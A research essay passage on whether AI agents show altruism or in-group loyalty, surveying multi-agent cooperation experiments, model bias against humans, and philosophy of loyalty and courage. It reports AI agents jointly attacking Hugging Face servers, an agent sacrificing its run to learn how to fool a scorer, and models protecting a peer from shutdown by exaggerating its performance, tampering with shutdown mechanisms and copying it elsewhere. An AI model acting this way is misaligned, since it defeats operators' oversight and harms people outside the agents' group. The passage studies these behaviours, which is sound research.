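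Researchers could test this by stopping KAM1196A just before its decision, editing its reasoning to say that the result has no value to anyone instead of high value to many, and letting it continue. If it still went ahead, the benefit to others probably didn't motivate it. If it didn't go ahead, a functionalist would have some evidence of a state that tracks others' interests and guides action. Someone who holds the motivational criterion would still want to know whether the agent valued the others' success for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as its own standing in the group.

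### An experiment to separate the explanations

Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such tests on the research model behind most of the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded studying how the behavior arose in training. They could only study what the agents happened to do in July, when orders, small losses to the agent and large benefits to others usually occurred together.

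An experiment could vary these separately. Researchers would place an agent in a secure copy of the test with simulated peers and offer it an opportunity to end its own run for information. They would vary whether another agent orders it to do so, whether the information would help hundreds of agents or none, and whether the agent expects its own answer to pass. With two settings for each, there are eight combinations. Three of them would be especially useful:

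| Situation | If shared reward taught it to maximize the group's total | If it obeys other agents | If it helps only when it has little to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| It expects to pass, and another agent orders a sacrifice that would help nobody | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |
| It expects to pass, and a sacrifice that nobody has requested would help hundreds | Volunteers | Continues its task | Continues its task |
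| It expects to fail, and a sacrifice that nobody has requested would help hundreds | Volunteers | Continues its task | Volunteers |

Researchers would need many runs of each combination because the same model can respond differently to the same situation. With 200 runs of each, a rise in the sacrifice rate from 30% to 45% would be about three times its standard error, so chance would be unlikely to explain it.

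Researchers could test for imitation by keeping the facts the same and changing only the language. Some agents would read about a "collective" that needs a "sacrifice", while others would read that one of several parallel processes could stop early. If the first group gave up their runs much more often, the story would be influencing them more than the benefit.

None of this would show where the behavior came from. To find out, researchers could make two copies of a model from before its multi-agent training and train both in groups on the same tasks. They would reward agents from one copy for their own answers and agents from the other for the group's total, then test both copies with each agent scored separately. If only the copy trained on the group's total gave up its own answers, shared reward would be the likely cause. If both did, working together would be enough to teach the behavior.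 If the original model already did it, the behavior would have come from earlier training, possibly from human writing. OpenAI could answer part of the question without an experiment by checking its records for whether the research model was ever given a reward that depended on other agents' answers.

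## Whether cooperation extends to unfamiliar partners

The agents that risked their scores in July 2026 did so for other agents, nearly all copies of the same model. Small game-playing agents also learn to cooperate with familiar partners, often copies of themselves. Researchers can replace those partners with unfamiliar ones, keep the rest of the game the same, and see whether the agents still cooperate.

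An agent that fails to cooperate with unfamiliar partners may lack the skill to work with them. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both want to let the other pass, yet keep stepping to the same side. Or the agent may not be disposed to help, like someone who sees a stranger struggling with a heavy door and walks on. Only a lack of disposition counts against calling an agent moral, but most experiments so far measure skill.

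### How agents develop private conventions

Many agents learn by *self-play*, training with copies of themselves. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) use a simple game to show what can go wrong. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid, with one green square above them and one below. Both get a reward when they stand on different green squares, regardless of who takes which.

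Suppose that early in training the red agent happens to go up 60% of the time. The blue agent would then succeed 60% of the time by going down but only 40% by going up, so training makes it go down more often. That makes going up more rewarding for the red agent, and eventually red always goes up, blue always goes down, and neither can do better by switching. Another training run could just as easily settle on the opposite. If researchers then pair the red agent from the first run with the blue agent from the second, both go up and neither scores, although each did perfectly with its own partner.

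Self-play had already produced programs that beat human experts at games like Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play works better in competition than in cooperation. An agent that prepares for a perfect opponent can only benefit from the opponent's mistakes, but an agent that counts on a perfect partner can be hurt by the partner's mistakes. In the paper's examples, the competitive agent expects 3 points and gets 7, while the cooperative agent expects 8 and gets 1. The paper also mentions agents that learned Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. These agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would have guessed.

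### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, and each soup earns both players 20 points. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other.

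Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents had trained by self-play, in a population of three, or with a model that imitated recorded human games. Those trained with the human model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. In some kitchens, a person and one of these agents outscored two people playing together.

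Many participants made little effort to cook and instead watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. The researchers excluded 41 games, including both these and some faulty ones. With the uncooperative games left in, the advantage over self-play agents fell just short of statistical significance. Excluding these games makes sense in a study of coordination, but it also removed the partners who didn't share the agent's goal.

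*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces *fictitious co-play*, a training method that does not need recordings of human games, which are expensive to collect. The researchers first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that different agents would settle on different conventions. They kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each agent, then trained a new agent with all 96 versions as partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

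The table gives the average number of dishes that pairs served in 540 steps, and shows how much the less skilled partners mattered.

| Partner in the test | Trained with partners at all three skill levels | Trained only with fully trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| A model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents of varying skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The number of training partners mattered less. When an agent was paired with the model of human play, the two made 8.4 dishes if the agent had trained with four partners instead of 32, and 10.8 if it had trained with 128.

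Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with several types of agent. Participants earned 10 cents a dish, and their average bonus of $6.74 works out to about 3.4 dishes a game across all partner types. They served significantly more dishes with the fictitious co-play agents than with any other type, and preferred them as partners. These agents also used the two pots about equally, as people do. One participant said that some partners seemed to know they had to move around people, while others got stuck until the person moved.

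### New kitchens as well as new cooks

An agent that copes with new partners may still fail if the kitchen's layout changes. Jha and colleagues went back to self-play but gave the agent a different kitchen in each game, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them. The idea is that a habit like "always go up" is useless if the green squares keep moving, so the agent has to learn something more general. In the game with the green squares, agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in a layout they had never seen, where perfect play would score about 0.955. In 100 new kitchens, fictitious co-play agents that had trained in a single kitchen scored zero.

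Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play with agents in two of the harder kitchens. Their own agents had never seen these kitchens but scored higher than fictitious co-play agents that had trained in them. A third type of agent, E3T, had also trained there and scored higher still, but people found Jha's agents more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and collided with them less. An agent can therefore be a better partner than its score indicates. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person who plays badly can lower the score.

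*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that varied environments don't always prevent private conventions. In one game, two agents score only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with Jha and colleagues' method coped well when the goals moved but did worse with unfamiliar partners. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a set of partners across many environments, then trained a new agent with them. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, agents trained with the older method scored about half as much as those trained with the new one. When 73 people played Overcooked with six types of agent, the new type had the highest average score, and participants rated it the most adaptable.

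These agents also learn to predict what the game will look like at the next step, which depends partly on what the partner does. Their internal states came to carry information about the partner's skill, and they acted differently with weak partners. In one situation, an agent with a skilled partner dropped its onion in the nearest pot, leaving the partner to bring another. With a beginner, it was more likely to walk to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup got cooked. The agent keeps track of how well its partner cooks rather than how its partner is faring, so this behavior does not by itself show the start of concern for others, even on a functionalist view.

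Other recent methods make training partners more varied. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts some game situations off limits during training, which exposes agents to many partners that play imperfectly. It reports better coordination with unfamiliar partners, including people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds partners with human limits on perception and movement. Much of this research assumes that the agents that do best with other agents do best with people, and the paper's planned human study will also test that assumption.

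Sometimes telling an agent the conventions is enough for it to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing programs instead of training a network. For Hanabi, they described human players' conventions in words, and the resulting programs outperformed other methods when paired with an unfamiliar bot. A few sentences can supply the information an agent lacks about conventions, but knowing how strangers play doesn't give it a reason to help them.

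### When the partner wants something else

In Overcooked, helping a partner cook also raises a player's own score. Participants in the human study for *CooT* (2025), another method for coordinating with new partners, had instructions to "serve as many of the orders as you can". Strouse and colleagues paid people for each dish. Both players therefore had the same goal, and an agent that stepped aside for a person with a full dish gave up nothing, because it also scored when the person delivered the soup.

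*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make, but a player who dislikes onions might reasonably collect only tomatoes. The partners used in fictitious co-play all learned to make onion soup because it scored best. An agent trained with them spoils the person's tomato soup. It can work well with many kinds of onion cook, but its training gave it no incentive to respond to what the person wanted. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that an agent will act in line with its partners' preferences or welfare.

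### Meeting strangers in Melting Pot

When agents have separate rewards, helping a stranger can lower the helper's own reward. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of tests that includes many games of this kind. Researchers can train agents in a game for as long as they like, then test them with players the agents have never met. These strangers are the minority in some tests and the majority in others. In one game, a stranger cleans the river only if others are cleaning it. Another test has no strangers and fills every position with copies of a single agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

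The researchers trained three types of agent in 21 games. Each type had a selfish and a *prosocial* version, except in purely competitive games, where they trained only the selfish one. Prosocial agents were trained to maximize the average reward of all the players. Overall, they scored lower than the selfish agents when they played with strangers. In some games they had done just as well as the selfish agents in training, but they had only learned to cooperate with cooperators, and unfamiliar defectors exploited them. The river-cleaning game was an exception, because only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better in it than agents that moved at random.

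Melting Pot's main score measures only what the tested agents earn for themselves, so the prosocial agents' scores don't show that they were less disposed to help. An agent that accepts losses for strangers will often score badly. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an agent that meets a defector earns 1 point more by defecting too, which would raise its Melting Pot score even though its partner earns 3 points less.

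Leibo and colleagues also found that, in the tests where the strangers weren't a minority, the strangers earned more on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. The exceptions were mainly cooking and chemistry games that the prosocial agents had never learned to play well enough to be useful. In chicken, a game in which mutual defection is worst for both players, the strangers earned much more, but their earnings were slightly less equal, probably because only some of them found a prosocial agent to exploit.

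These earnings are the closest thing in the Melting Pot results to evidence of a disposition to help strangers. But during training, every player's reward counted towards each prosocial agent's own. The agents never met anyone whose reward didn't count, so they had no reason to learn to treat such players differently. They may have helped strangers because they didn't distinguish them from their usual partners. In the river-cleaning game, the agents also couldn't easily have kept strangers from benefiting.

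*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 games and 250 tests. Prosocial agents again scored lower overall, but they did best in the river-cleaning game, in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and in some harvesting games. An agent's score can be a poor guide to its disposition, however. In one cooking test, an agent that moved at random outscored every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent strangers. In a game called Coins, all the trained agents appeared to do well, but only because random play did so badly. When the researchers watched them play, they saw that none had learned to cooperate.

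In a later contest, 23 teams entered agents, and the organizers tested the final entries in 51 situations the teams hadn't seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the pattern of scores to estimate how well each entry handled different demands for cooperation. The top entries were more likely to score highly where no cooperation was needed, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winning team had written rules by hand for particular games.

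### An experiment that varies only the beneficiary

To measure an agent's disposition to help, researchers would have to keep the agent and what it gives up by helping the same, and change only who benefits. Suppose an agent collects apples worth 1 point each, and another player sometimes gets shut behind a gate. If the agent holds down a lever for 20 steps, the other player gets out and can reach 10 apples. The agent could have collected 4 apples in that time.

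The trapped players would differ in three ways. A colored badge would show whether a player belonged to the agent's *group*, the community the agent had trained with. A stripe on the badge would show whether there was a *reward link*, meaning that the player's apples had counted towards the agent's reward in training. Some players would carry a key to an orchard that the agent couldn't open alone, which would make them *useful* later. The players would otherwise be identical, because they would all run the same program, one the agent had never encountered.

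The agent would meet every kind of player in training, so that it could learn what the badges and keys meant. But it would have the chance to free only members of its group whose apples counted. It would then know how to use the lever, and training wouldn't have taught it to refuse anyone. There are eight kinds of trapped player, and four of them would be especially informative:

| Trapped player | If the agent follows the reward link | If it favors its group | If it helps those who can help it | If it responds to need |
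|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group member, apples don't count, no key | Leaves it | Frees it | Leaves it | Frees it |
| Outsider, apples count, no key | Frees it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Frees it |
| Outsider, apples don't count, has a key | Leaves it | Leaves it | Frees it | Frees it |
| Outsider, apples don't count, no key | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Frees it |

Agents that weigh others' rewards by relatedness, like those of Rosseau and colleagues, would probably free outsiders only if the outsiders were similar enough to them. The last row is the most important because the agent has nothing to gain from freeing the kind of player described there.

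Either result would need a further check. If the agent left outsiders behind the gate, the researchers could place 10 apples where the agent could reach them only once the gate was open. If it then freed outsiders as reliably as group members, it already had the skill to free them but lacked the disposition. If the agent instead freed everyone in the original test, the researchers could remove the apples that the trapped player would have reached. An agent that still held down the lever would probably be acting out of habit, like the script that saves the stranger in the flooding room by accident.

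The researchers could also vary how many apples the agent loses by freeing another player. Suppose it frees group members when it loses at most 6 apples, but frees outsiders only when it loses at most 1. Since a freed player gains 10 apples, the agent acts as if a group member's apple were worth 0.6 of its own and an outsider's only 0.1. Measuring this would reveal a bias that counting rescues could miss when the agent loses little by helping.

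People could control some of the trapped players. But a small agent would see each person only as another figure on the grid, so even if it freed them all, that would be weak evidence of how an agent that knows what people are would treat them.

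## How language-model agents treat humans and other outsiders

Unlike small game-playing agents, language models have learned about people from text full of examples of how to treat them. One prediction is that models learn norms from this text, such as not harming people, and that these norms protect the humans they deal with. A rival prediction is that training in groups makes agents loyal to one another, and that this loyalty competes with the norms. The joint attack by agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to support the second prediction, but a single incident can't show that loyalty was the cause. Several experiments measure more directly how models treat outsiders, though few involve real people.

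### Dividing points between two arbitrary groups

People will favor their own group even when it was formed on trivial grounds, as the psychologist Henri Tajfel found in experiments published in 1970. Participants divided rewards between other people and tended to give more to members of their own group (the *in-group*) than to everyone else (the *out-group*).

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated this with 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They split the agents at random into two equal groups. On each trial, an agent divided points between two others by choosing a column from a table with two rows and 13 columns. In one table, column 1 gives 18 points to the recipient in the top row and 6 to the one in the bottom row, and column 7 gives each 12. The agent received no points from its own choice and knew only which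 group each recipient belonged to.

In the three kinds of table, each extra point for one recipient took two points, one point or half a point from the other. When the recipients came from different groups, the in-group member was always in the top row, so choosing a lower-numbered column meant more favoritism.

| Loss to the other recipient per point gained | Average column, all agents | Average column, out-group described as human |
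|---|---|---|
| Two points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| One point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the averages stayed between 6.5 and 7.1, close to the even split in column 7. With one recipient from each group, the agents favored their own group. An average of 4.17 in the one-point table means about 15 points for the in-group member and 9 for the other. This favoritism grew over repeated trials.

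In the other version of the experiment, all 64 agents formed one group and learned that everyone in the other group was human. The favoritism disappeared, but it came back when the researchers led agents to doubt that the others were human. In the one-point table, the average column fell to 6.4 when the doubt had the least effect and to 2.9 when it had the most. A simple safeguard against such false beliefs made the choices even-handed again.

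Wang and colleagues think the models learned group bias from human writing, along with a norm about humans that suppresses the bias only while an agent believes a human is involved. If they are right, this would support the prediction about human norms, but the protection would be fragile.

The largest effect, in the half-point table, is the hardest to interpret. The middle column takes 2 points from each recipient, for a total of −4, while column 1 gives one recipient 19 points and the other −14, for a total of 5. An agent that wanted a high total would choose a column at one end, and might favor its own group only when choosing between the two ends. The two-point table is better evidence because the agents favored their group there even though doing so lowered the total, which is −9 in column 1 and 0 in the middle column.

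It is also unclear what the word "human" changed. The prompts described each agent as a pupil at a boarding school and called the recipients students too, so the agents may have treated everyone in the first version as a human character. "Human" may have mattered because it suggested real people rather than characters in a story, although no humans took part. The prompt also said that each agent's own result depended on how others divided their points, so an agent might have favored its group in the hope of receiving points in return.

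Other evidence confirms that models can learn bias against outsiders, as well as norms, from human writing. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to continue text, favored the in-group and disparaged the out-group. Some models with further training did too. If further training reduces this bias, any protection humans have may come more from that training than from the human writing the models learned from.

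### Regard for other models

For a language model, outsiders include other companies' models as well as humans. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how models treat one another in simulated workplaces. They define *welfare regard* as a tendency to consider whether one's conduct would be good or bad for another being that might have a welfare. The concern must be for that being's own sake, regardless of its usefulness to others. This is close to psychological altruism, except that the other being may be a machine.

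They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in seven settings. The table describes five of them. In the other two, which also involved coworkers, a model could share software-testing capacity or purchased resources.

| Role | Situation | What counted as regard | Who showed it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A subagent receives abusive comments on its code | Comforting it or reporting the reviewer | Claude (comfort) |
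| Coworker | The model's jobs fill a shared computing queue, so another agent can't start | Giving up places in the queue | Grok |
| Peer | Another agent writes that it is struggling with a proof | Comfort or an offer of help | Kimi (comfort), Gemini (help) |
| Researcher | A user requests an experiment that might distress a model | Voicing concern, refusing or adding protections | Claude |
| Monitor | One agent is abusive to another | Stepping in | Grok |

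Averaged over the seven settings, Claude showed regard 38% of the time and the other models 27–32%. Kimi came second and GPT last. These averages include both kind words and real concessions, which don't always go together. Claude was more willing to comfort other models than to give things up for them, while GPT was the reverse. In the computing queue, a model that gave up places risked missing its own deadline. Grok gave up places most often, followed by GPT and then a group that included Claude.

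Claude's willingness to help also depended on what helping would sacrifice. In a version of the monitor setting, the researchers told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in. In three of the six conversations tested, it always stepped in when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. In the other three, the number made no difference. This was not a test of self-sacrifice, because the loss fell on others. A version of the peer setting came closer, because Claude had to abandon its own task to help. It kept working if the other agent sounded no more than moderately upset, but nearly always helped one that described itself as completely stuck and failing.

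A line of instructions could matter as much as another agent's needs in Claude's decisions about sharing testing capacity. Claude almost always shared when its instructions made it responsible for all the agents that needed the capacity, but almost never when they made it responsible for its own service.

Claude showed regard for models of its own family 48% of the time and for other companies' models 36% of the time. It favored its own family in five of the seven settings, although the gap in one of them disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. Gemini also favored its own family, mainly in the manager and peer settings, but Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated other companies' models.

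To find out what Claude was responding to, the researchers switched the labels in the setting with purchased resources. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 51% of the time when it was labeled Opus 4.8, but gave them to Opus 4.8 only 15% of the time when it was labeled GPT-5.5. It therefore favored the Opus name, regardless of which model had it. Its explanations typically didn't mention this. It usually said that sharing with a supposed Claude was efficient, and that it kept resources from others because it needed to focus on its own task. A name gives a model little more information than "Group A" does, although a model might have some reason to trust its own family if it expects them to reason as it does.

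Cassel and colleagues say they measured only *apparent* welfare regard, because the same conduct could have other causes. A model might share resources because it assumes everyone is working towards the same goal, or because it sees itself and the others as one collective. It might comfort another agent because people do so, or avoid anything that resembles harm without considering whether there is anyone to harm. In the researcher setting, Claude gave a welfare reason for 83% of its protective actions and Grok for 2%, but a stated reason may not be the real one. Cassel and colleagues also had to assume that kind words and finished tasks, which are good for people, would be good for a model if anything is.

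All the recipients were AI models, so we can't tell from this study whether any model would rather help an AI than a human.

### A taste for model-written text

Models could also disadvantage humans without any regard for other models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item. They used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and never mentioned in the prompts who had written which description. For comparison, 13 human research assistants made the same kind of choice, with six judging each kind of item.

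| Item | People who chose GPT-4's text | Models that chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

When the text came from GPT-3.5, an older model, the gap was still large for products (29% against 66%) but almost absent for films. Laurito and colleagues regard the pattern as an implicit bias against humans. If companies let models choose suppliers or applicants, people who write their own descriptions could be chosen less often.

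The models' motives wouldn't change this harm, but they do determine whether the preference is group loyalty. A loyal model favors a text because of who wrote it, whereas a model that likes a certain style would favor the same text even if a person had written it. If the models were loyal to themselves, each should have preferred its own descriptions to those by other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this in 21,828 of the original choices. After allowing for how much the models liked each writer overall, he found that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A preference of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data.

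The remaining explanation is that the models share a preference for model-written text. This preference could still reflect loyalty to AI in general, if the models could somehow tell that an AI wrote the text. Researchers could check by switching the labels, as Cassel and colleagues did. If models still chose the same text when it was labeled "written by a human", they would be responding to its style.

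### Moral rewards for a language model

Training can also target how a model treats others. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma 2, a small Google language model with about two billion parameters, with the moral rewards they had designed for simple game-playing agents.

The model played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs that Leibo and colleagues used. The prompt included these payoffs and the players' last moves, but labeled the moves "action1" and "action2" and did not name the game. The opponent was either a second copy of the model, also learning, or a program that repeated the model's last move.

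The model learned to defect when its reward was its own points. When it instead lost 3 points for defecting against a player that had just cooperated, it almost completely stopped doing so. It learned to cooperate with the program when its reward was both players' combined points. Models that were trained on their own points first and switched to a moral reward halfway through partly unlearned their selfish strategy.

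Tennant and colleagues tested how far the training carried over to four other games, with new names for the moves and an opponent that moved at random. The model trained with the penalty hardly ever defected against a cooperator in any of them. It usually defected against a defector, so it had learned a rule that depended on what the other player had done.

The model trained on the total cooperated in every game, including one where players raise the total by defecting. It had learned to cooperate rather than to benefit everyone, much as the CoinRun agent had only learned to run to the right. It may not even have learned to cooperate in general. The new names were "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting, so a model that had only learned to pick the lower number would have done just as well. When the researchers kept the original names but swapped their meanings, the models couldn't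 adjust.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the moral training generalizes. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained a larger model, GPT-4o, on the choices that a selfish or a moral player would make, but it too drew its training examples from a single game. Even if the training carried over perfectly from one table of payoffs to another, we would still know little about how a model treats a customer or a stranger.

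### Cooperation with similar models and with people

Without special training, models often abandon moral conduct when it conflicts with their interests. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed models in repeated social dilemmas with an explicit moral context, and many still failed to act morally, particularly when doing so would lower their payoff.

The ordinary training that turns a base model into an assistant doesn't seem to make it more cooperative. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models before and after such training, with copies of each version playing one another for 200 rounds. In one game, a player could pay to benefit two others. When players could see the last 40 rounds, base models paid about 54% of the time and the fully trained versions about 10%. The base models may have been choosing almost at random rather than being generous,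 since they paid about as often when the benefit to others was small as when it was large. Still, the trained versions' low rate shows that models don't automatically cooperate with their own copies.

Language models may cooperate with a partner if they are told that it resembles them. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Eight of them almost always defected. The researchers then told each model how similar its partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six models cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated up to 70% of the time at a score of 80% but not at all at the highest scores.

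The models' reasoning suggests that this behavior is self-interested, though it looks like loyalty. Suppose a model takes a score of 80% to mean that its partner will make the same choice 80% of the time and otherwise defect. If each player earns 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing, then cooperating earns the model an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points and defecting earns it only 1. The models reasoned this way much more often as the score rose, and they rarely showed concern for the players' joint welfare. A human would benefit from this reasoning only if the model believed that the human made decisions the same way it did.

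Training with many different partners can also lead agents to cooperate without concern for each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained this way learned to adapt to whoever they were playing. This made them open to pressure, and they came to cooperate because each could extort the other. The paper suggests that the same process could work in large general-purpose models. If so, people who can't pressure an agent might get little cooperation from it.

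Experiments with real people are less common. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes three. In a 2023 study by Bauer and colleagues, a GPT model often cooperated with an anonymous person in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and its choices fit a concern for both players' welfare better than self-interest. In a 2024 study, people and a model cooperated at high rates when the model's instructions told it to care about fairness. Another 2024 study found that people were less generous and cooperative when they knew their partner was GPT, so a cooperative agent may meet people who don't cooperate in return. Communication might help, but *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which compares games against an AI with games against another person, notes that hardly any studies have tested it in this setting.

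### Human norms and loyalty to other agents

The prediction that human norms protect people has more experimental support so far. The evidence includes the minimal-group experiment, the cooperative GPT model, and a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which most models sent less money to AI partners than to humans in trust games. But models in such games give up only imaginary points or money. In the minimal-group experiment they gave up nothing, and the protection failed when they doubted that a human was present. Agents that break into a company's servers meet no one they would recognize as a person, which may partly explain why so few of the agents in July 2026 held back.

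Models sometimes side with other models against people's wishes. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues in which all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, against their operators' intentions. They exaggerated its performance, tampered with the shutdown mechanism or copied the model elsewhere. This behavior resembles the loyalty that the other prediction describes more than a preference for model-written text does. The study doesn't show that training in groups produced the loyalty, since models could also have learned from human stories to protect a comrade.

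The role of group training is the weakest part of that prediction. *Reward sacrifice in the hugging face incident may generalize*, a blog post from September 2026, considers whether such training taught agents to give up their own scores. The page also includes the objection that companies typically reward a model for its own answers and don't have it compete against other versions of itself. This objection is weaker for OpenAI, because it reports having trained agents to work together. But none of these experiments compares the same model before and after group training, so none can show what that training adds.

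They also do not measure how much a model would give up for a human and for another agent in otherwise identical situations. With both measurements, researchers could tell whether loyalty to agents competes with concern for humans. Suppose a model would give up 10% of its chance of passing a test to help either a human or another agent. If, after group training, it would give up 30% for an agent and still 10% for a human, it would have become more loyal to agents without caring less about people. If it would give up only 2% for a human, its loyalty to agents would have displaced some of its concern for humans. Even if the figure for humans stayed at 10%, the model might still choose the agent when it could help only one of them, or when helping the agent meant harming the human, so researchers would have to test those choices separately.

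## Whether sacrifice for one's own group is moral when outsiders pay

An agent that helped its fellow agents in a way that harmed people might still be making a real sacrifice, if it gave up something it wanted because it cared how the others fared. Soldiers who die for one another in an unjust war raise the same problem, as does a gang member who goes to prison rather than inform on a friend. Their devotion is genuine, but people outside the group are harmed by it.

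### The courage of a murderer

In her 1978 essay "Virtues and Vices", the philosopher Philippa Foot discussed a simpler case, in which someone faces real danger to commit a murder for money. She noticed that people will say the murder "took courage" but hesitate to call it a courageous act. She explained this by comparing virtues to poisons, in a passage that *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009) quotes. Arsenic is a poison, but it doesn't act as one everywhere (doctors treat one form of leukemia with it). Similarly, courage is a virtue because it characteristically produces good action, but it isn't operating as a virtue in the murderer.

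One reader of that blog post disagreed, citing a Nazi who sacrifices himself for his cause. Most people would prefer Nazis to be weak and cowardly so that their cause would fail, but the reader still found something to admire in the man's courage. The reply was that Foot doesn't exactly deny that the Nazi has the virtue. Anyone who rejects her view needs a different account of what virtues characteristically do.

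In a passage that Dearden quotes in *Error and Ignorance in Ethics*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie calls courage a strength that makes people more likely to achieve whatever they set out to do. On this view, courage that helps a murderer kill is still courage. By contrast, Brink (2006) explains that Socrates, Plato and Aristotle thought virtues had to be admirable, so standing firm in battle for an unjust cause isn't courage. *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, a blog post written as an imaginary dialogue, even calls the murderer a coward for obeying his greed instead of his conscience. This seems implausible, since a greedy man can be fearless.

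Nobody in this dispute thinks courage makes the murder any better, and it may make matters worse. *Unity of the Virtues* quotes the philosopher Peter Geach, who pointed out that tyrants would cause much more suffering if their minions were incorruptible and hard-working. A group of agents with a harmful project would likewise be more dangerous if its members were willing to sacrifice themselves for it.

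Foot later wrote, in 1989, that we may speak of an act of courage when the evil end is distant from the act, as when a man saves his companions during an unjust war (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philippa Foot*, 2018). An agent that used up its own budget to rescue another agent's crashed run might count as courageous in this sense, but an agent that ended its run to find out how to fool a scorer would not, because the purpose of its sacrifice is to cheat.

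### Whether loyalty is good in itself

Loyalty may seem more likely than courage to make such an act moral, because it already involves concern for someone else's good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty*, John Kleinig defends loyalty, which he describes as persevering in an association that one values for its own sake, even to one's own disadvantage. He calls it an *executive* virtue, like sincerity or conscientiousness, which helps people carry out what kindness and other virtues require. All of these traits can serve bad ends, but Kleinig thinks a person without them would be seriously deficient.

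He supports this with the example of a Nazi who takes bribes to let Jews escape. One could fault this man both for being self-serving and for having a defective capacity to form close bonds. But the example mixes disloyalty with greed. A guard who lets prisoners escape for nothing, because what his comrades are doing horrifies him, betrays them just as thoroughly, and nobody should think less of him for it.

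Kleinig could answer that this guard isn't disloyal, because his comrades have forfeited their claim to his loyalty. He makes a similar point about whistleblowers in his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the philosopher Simon Keller's 2007 book, *The Limits of Loyalty*. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the claims of loyalty depend on what the group does, which brings Kleinig close to his critics' position.

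Keller, one of them, argues that loyalty is neither a value nor a virtue, though particular loyalties can be valuable and even obligatory. In a review of Kleinig's *On Loyalty and Loyalties*, he accepts that people couldn't have a good social life without loyalty, but denies that this makes it a virtue. Children's play, fiction and some scientific discoveries all depend on pretending, yet nobody considers a general readiness to pretend a virtue. Keller also doubts that loyalty is a single trait, since sticking with a friend has little in common with sticking with a profession.

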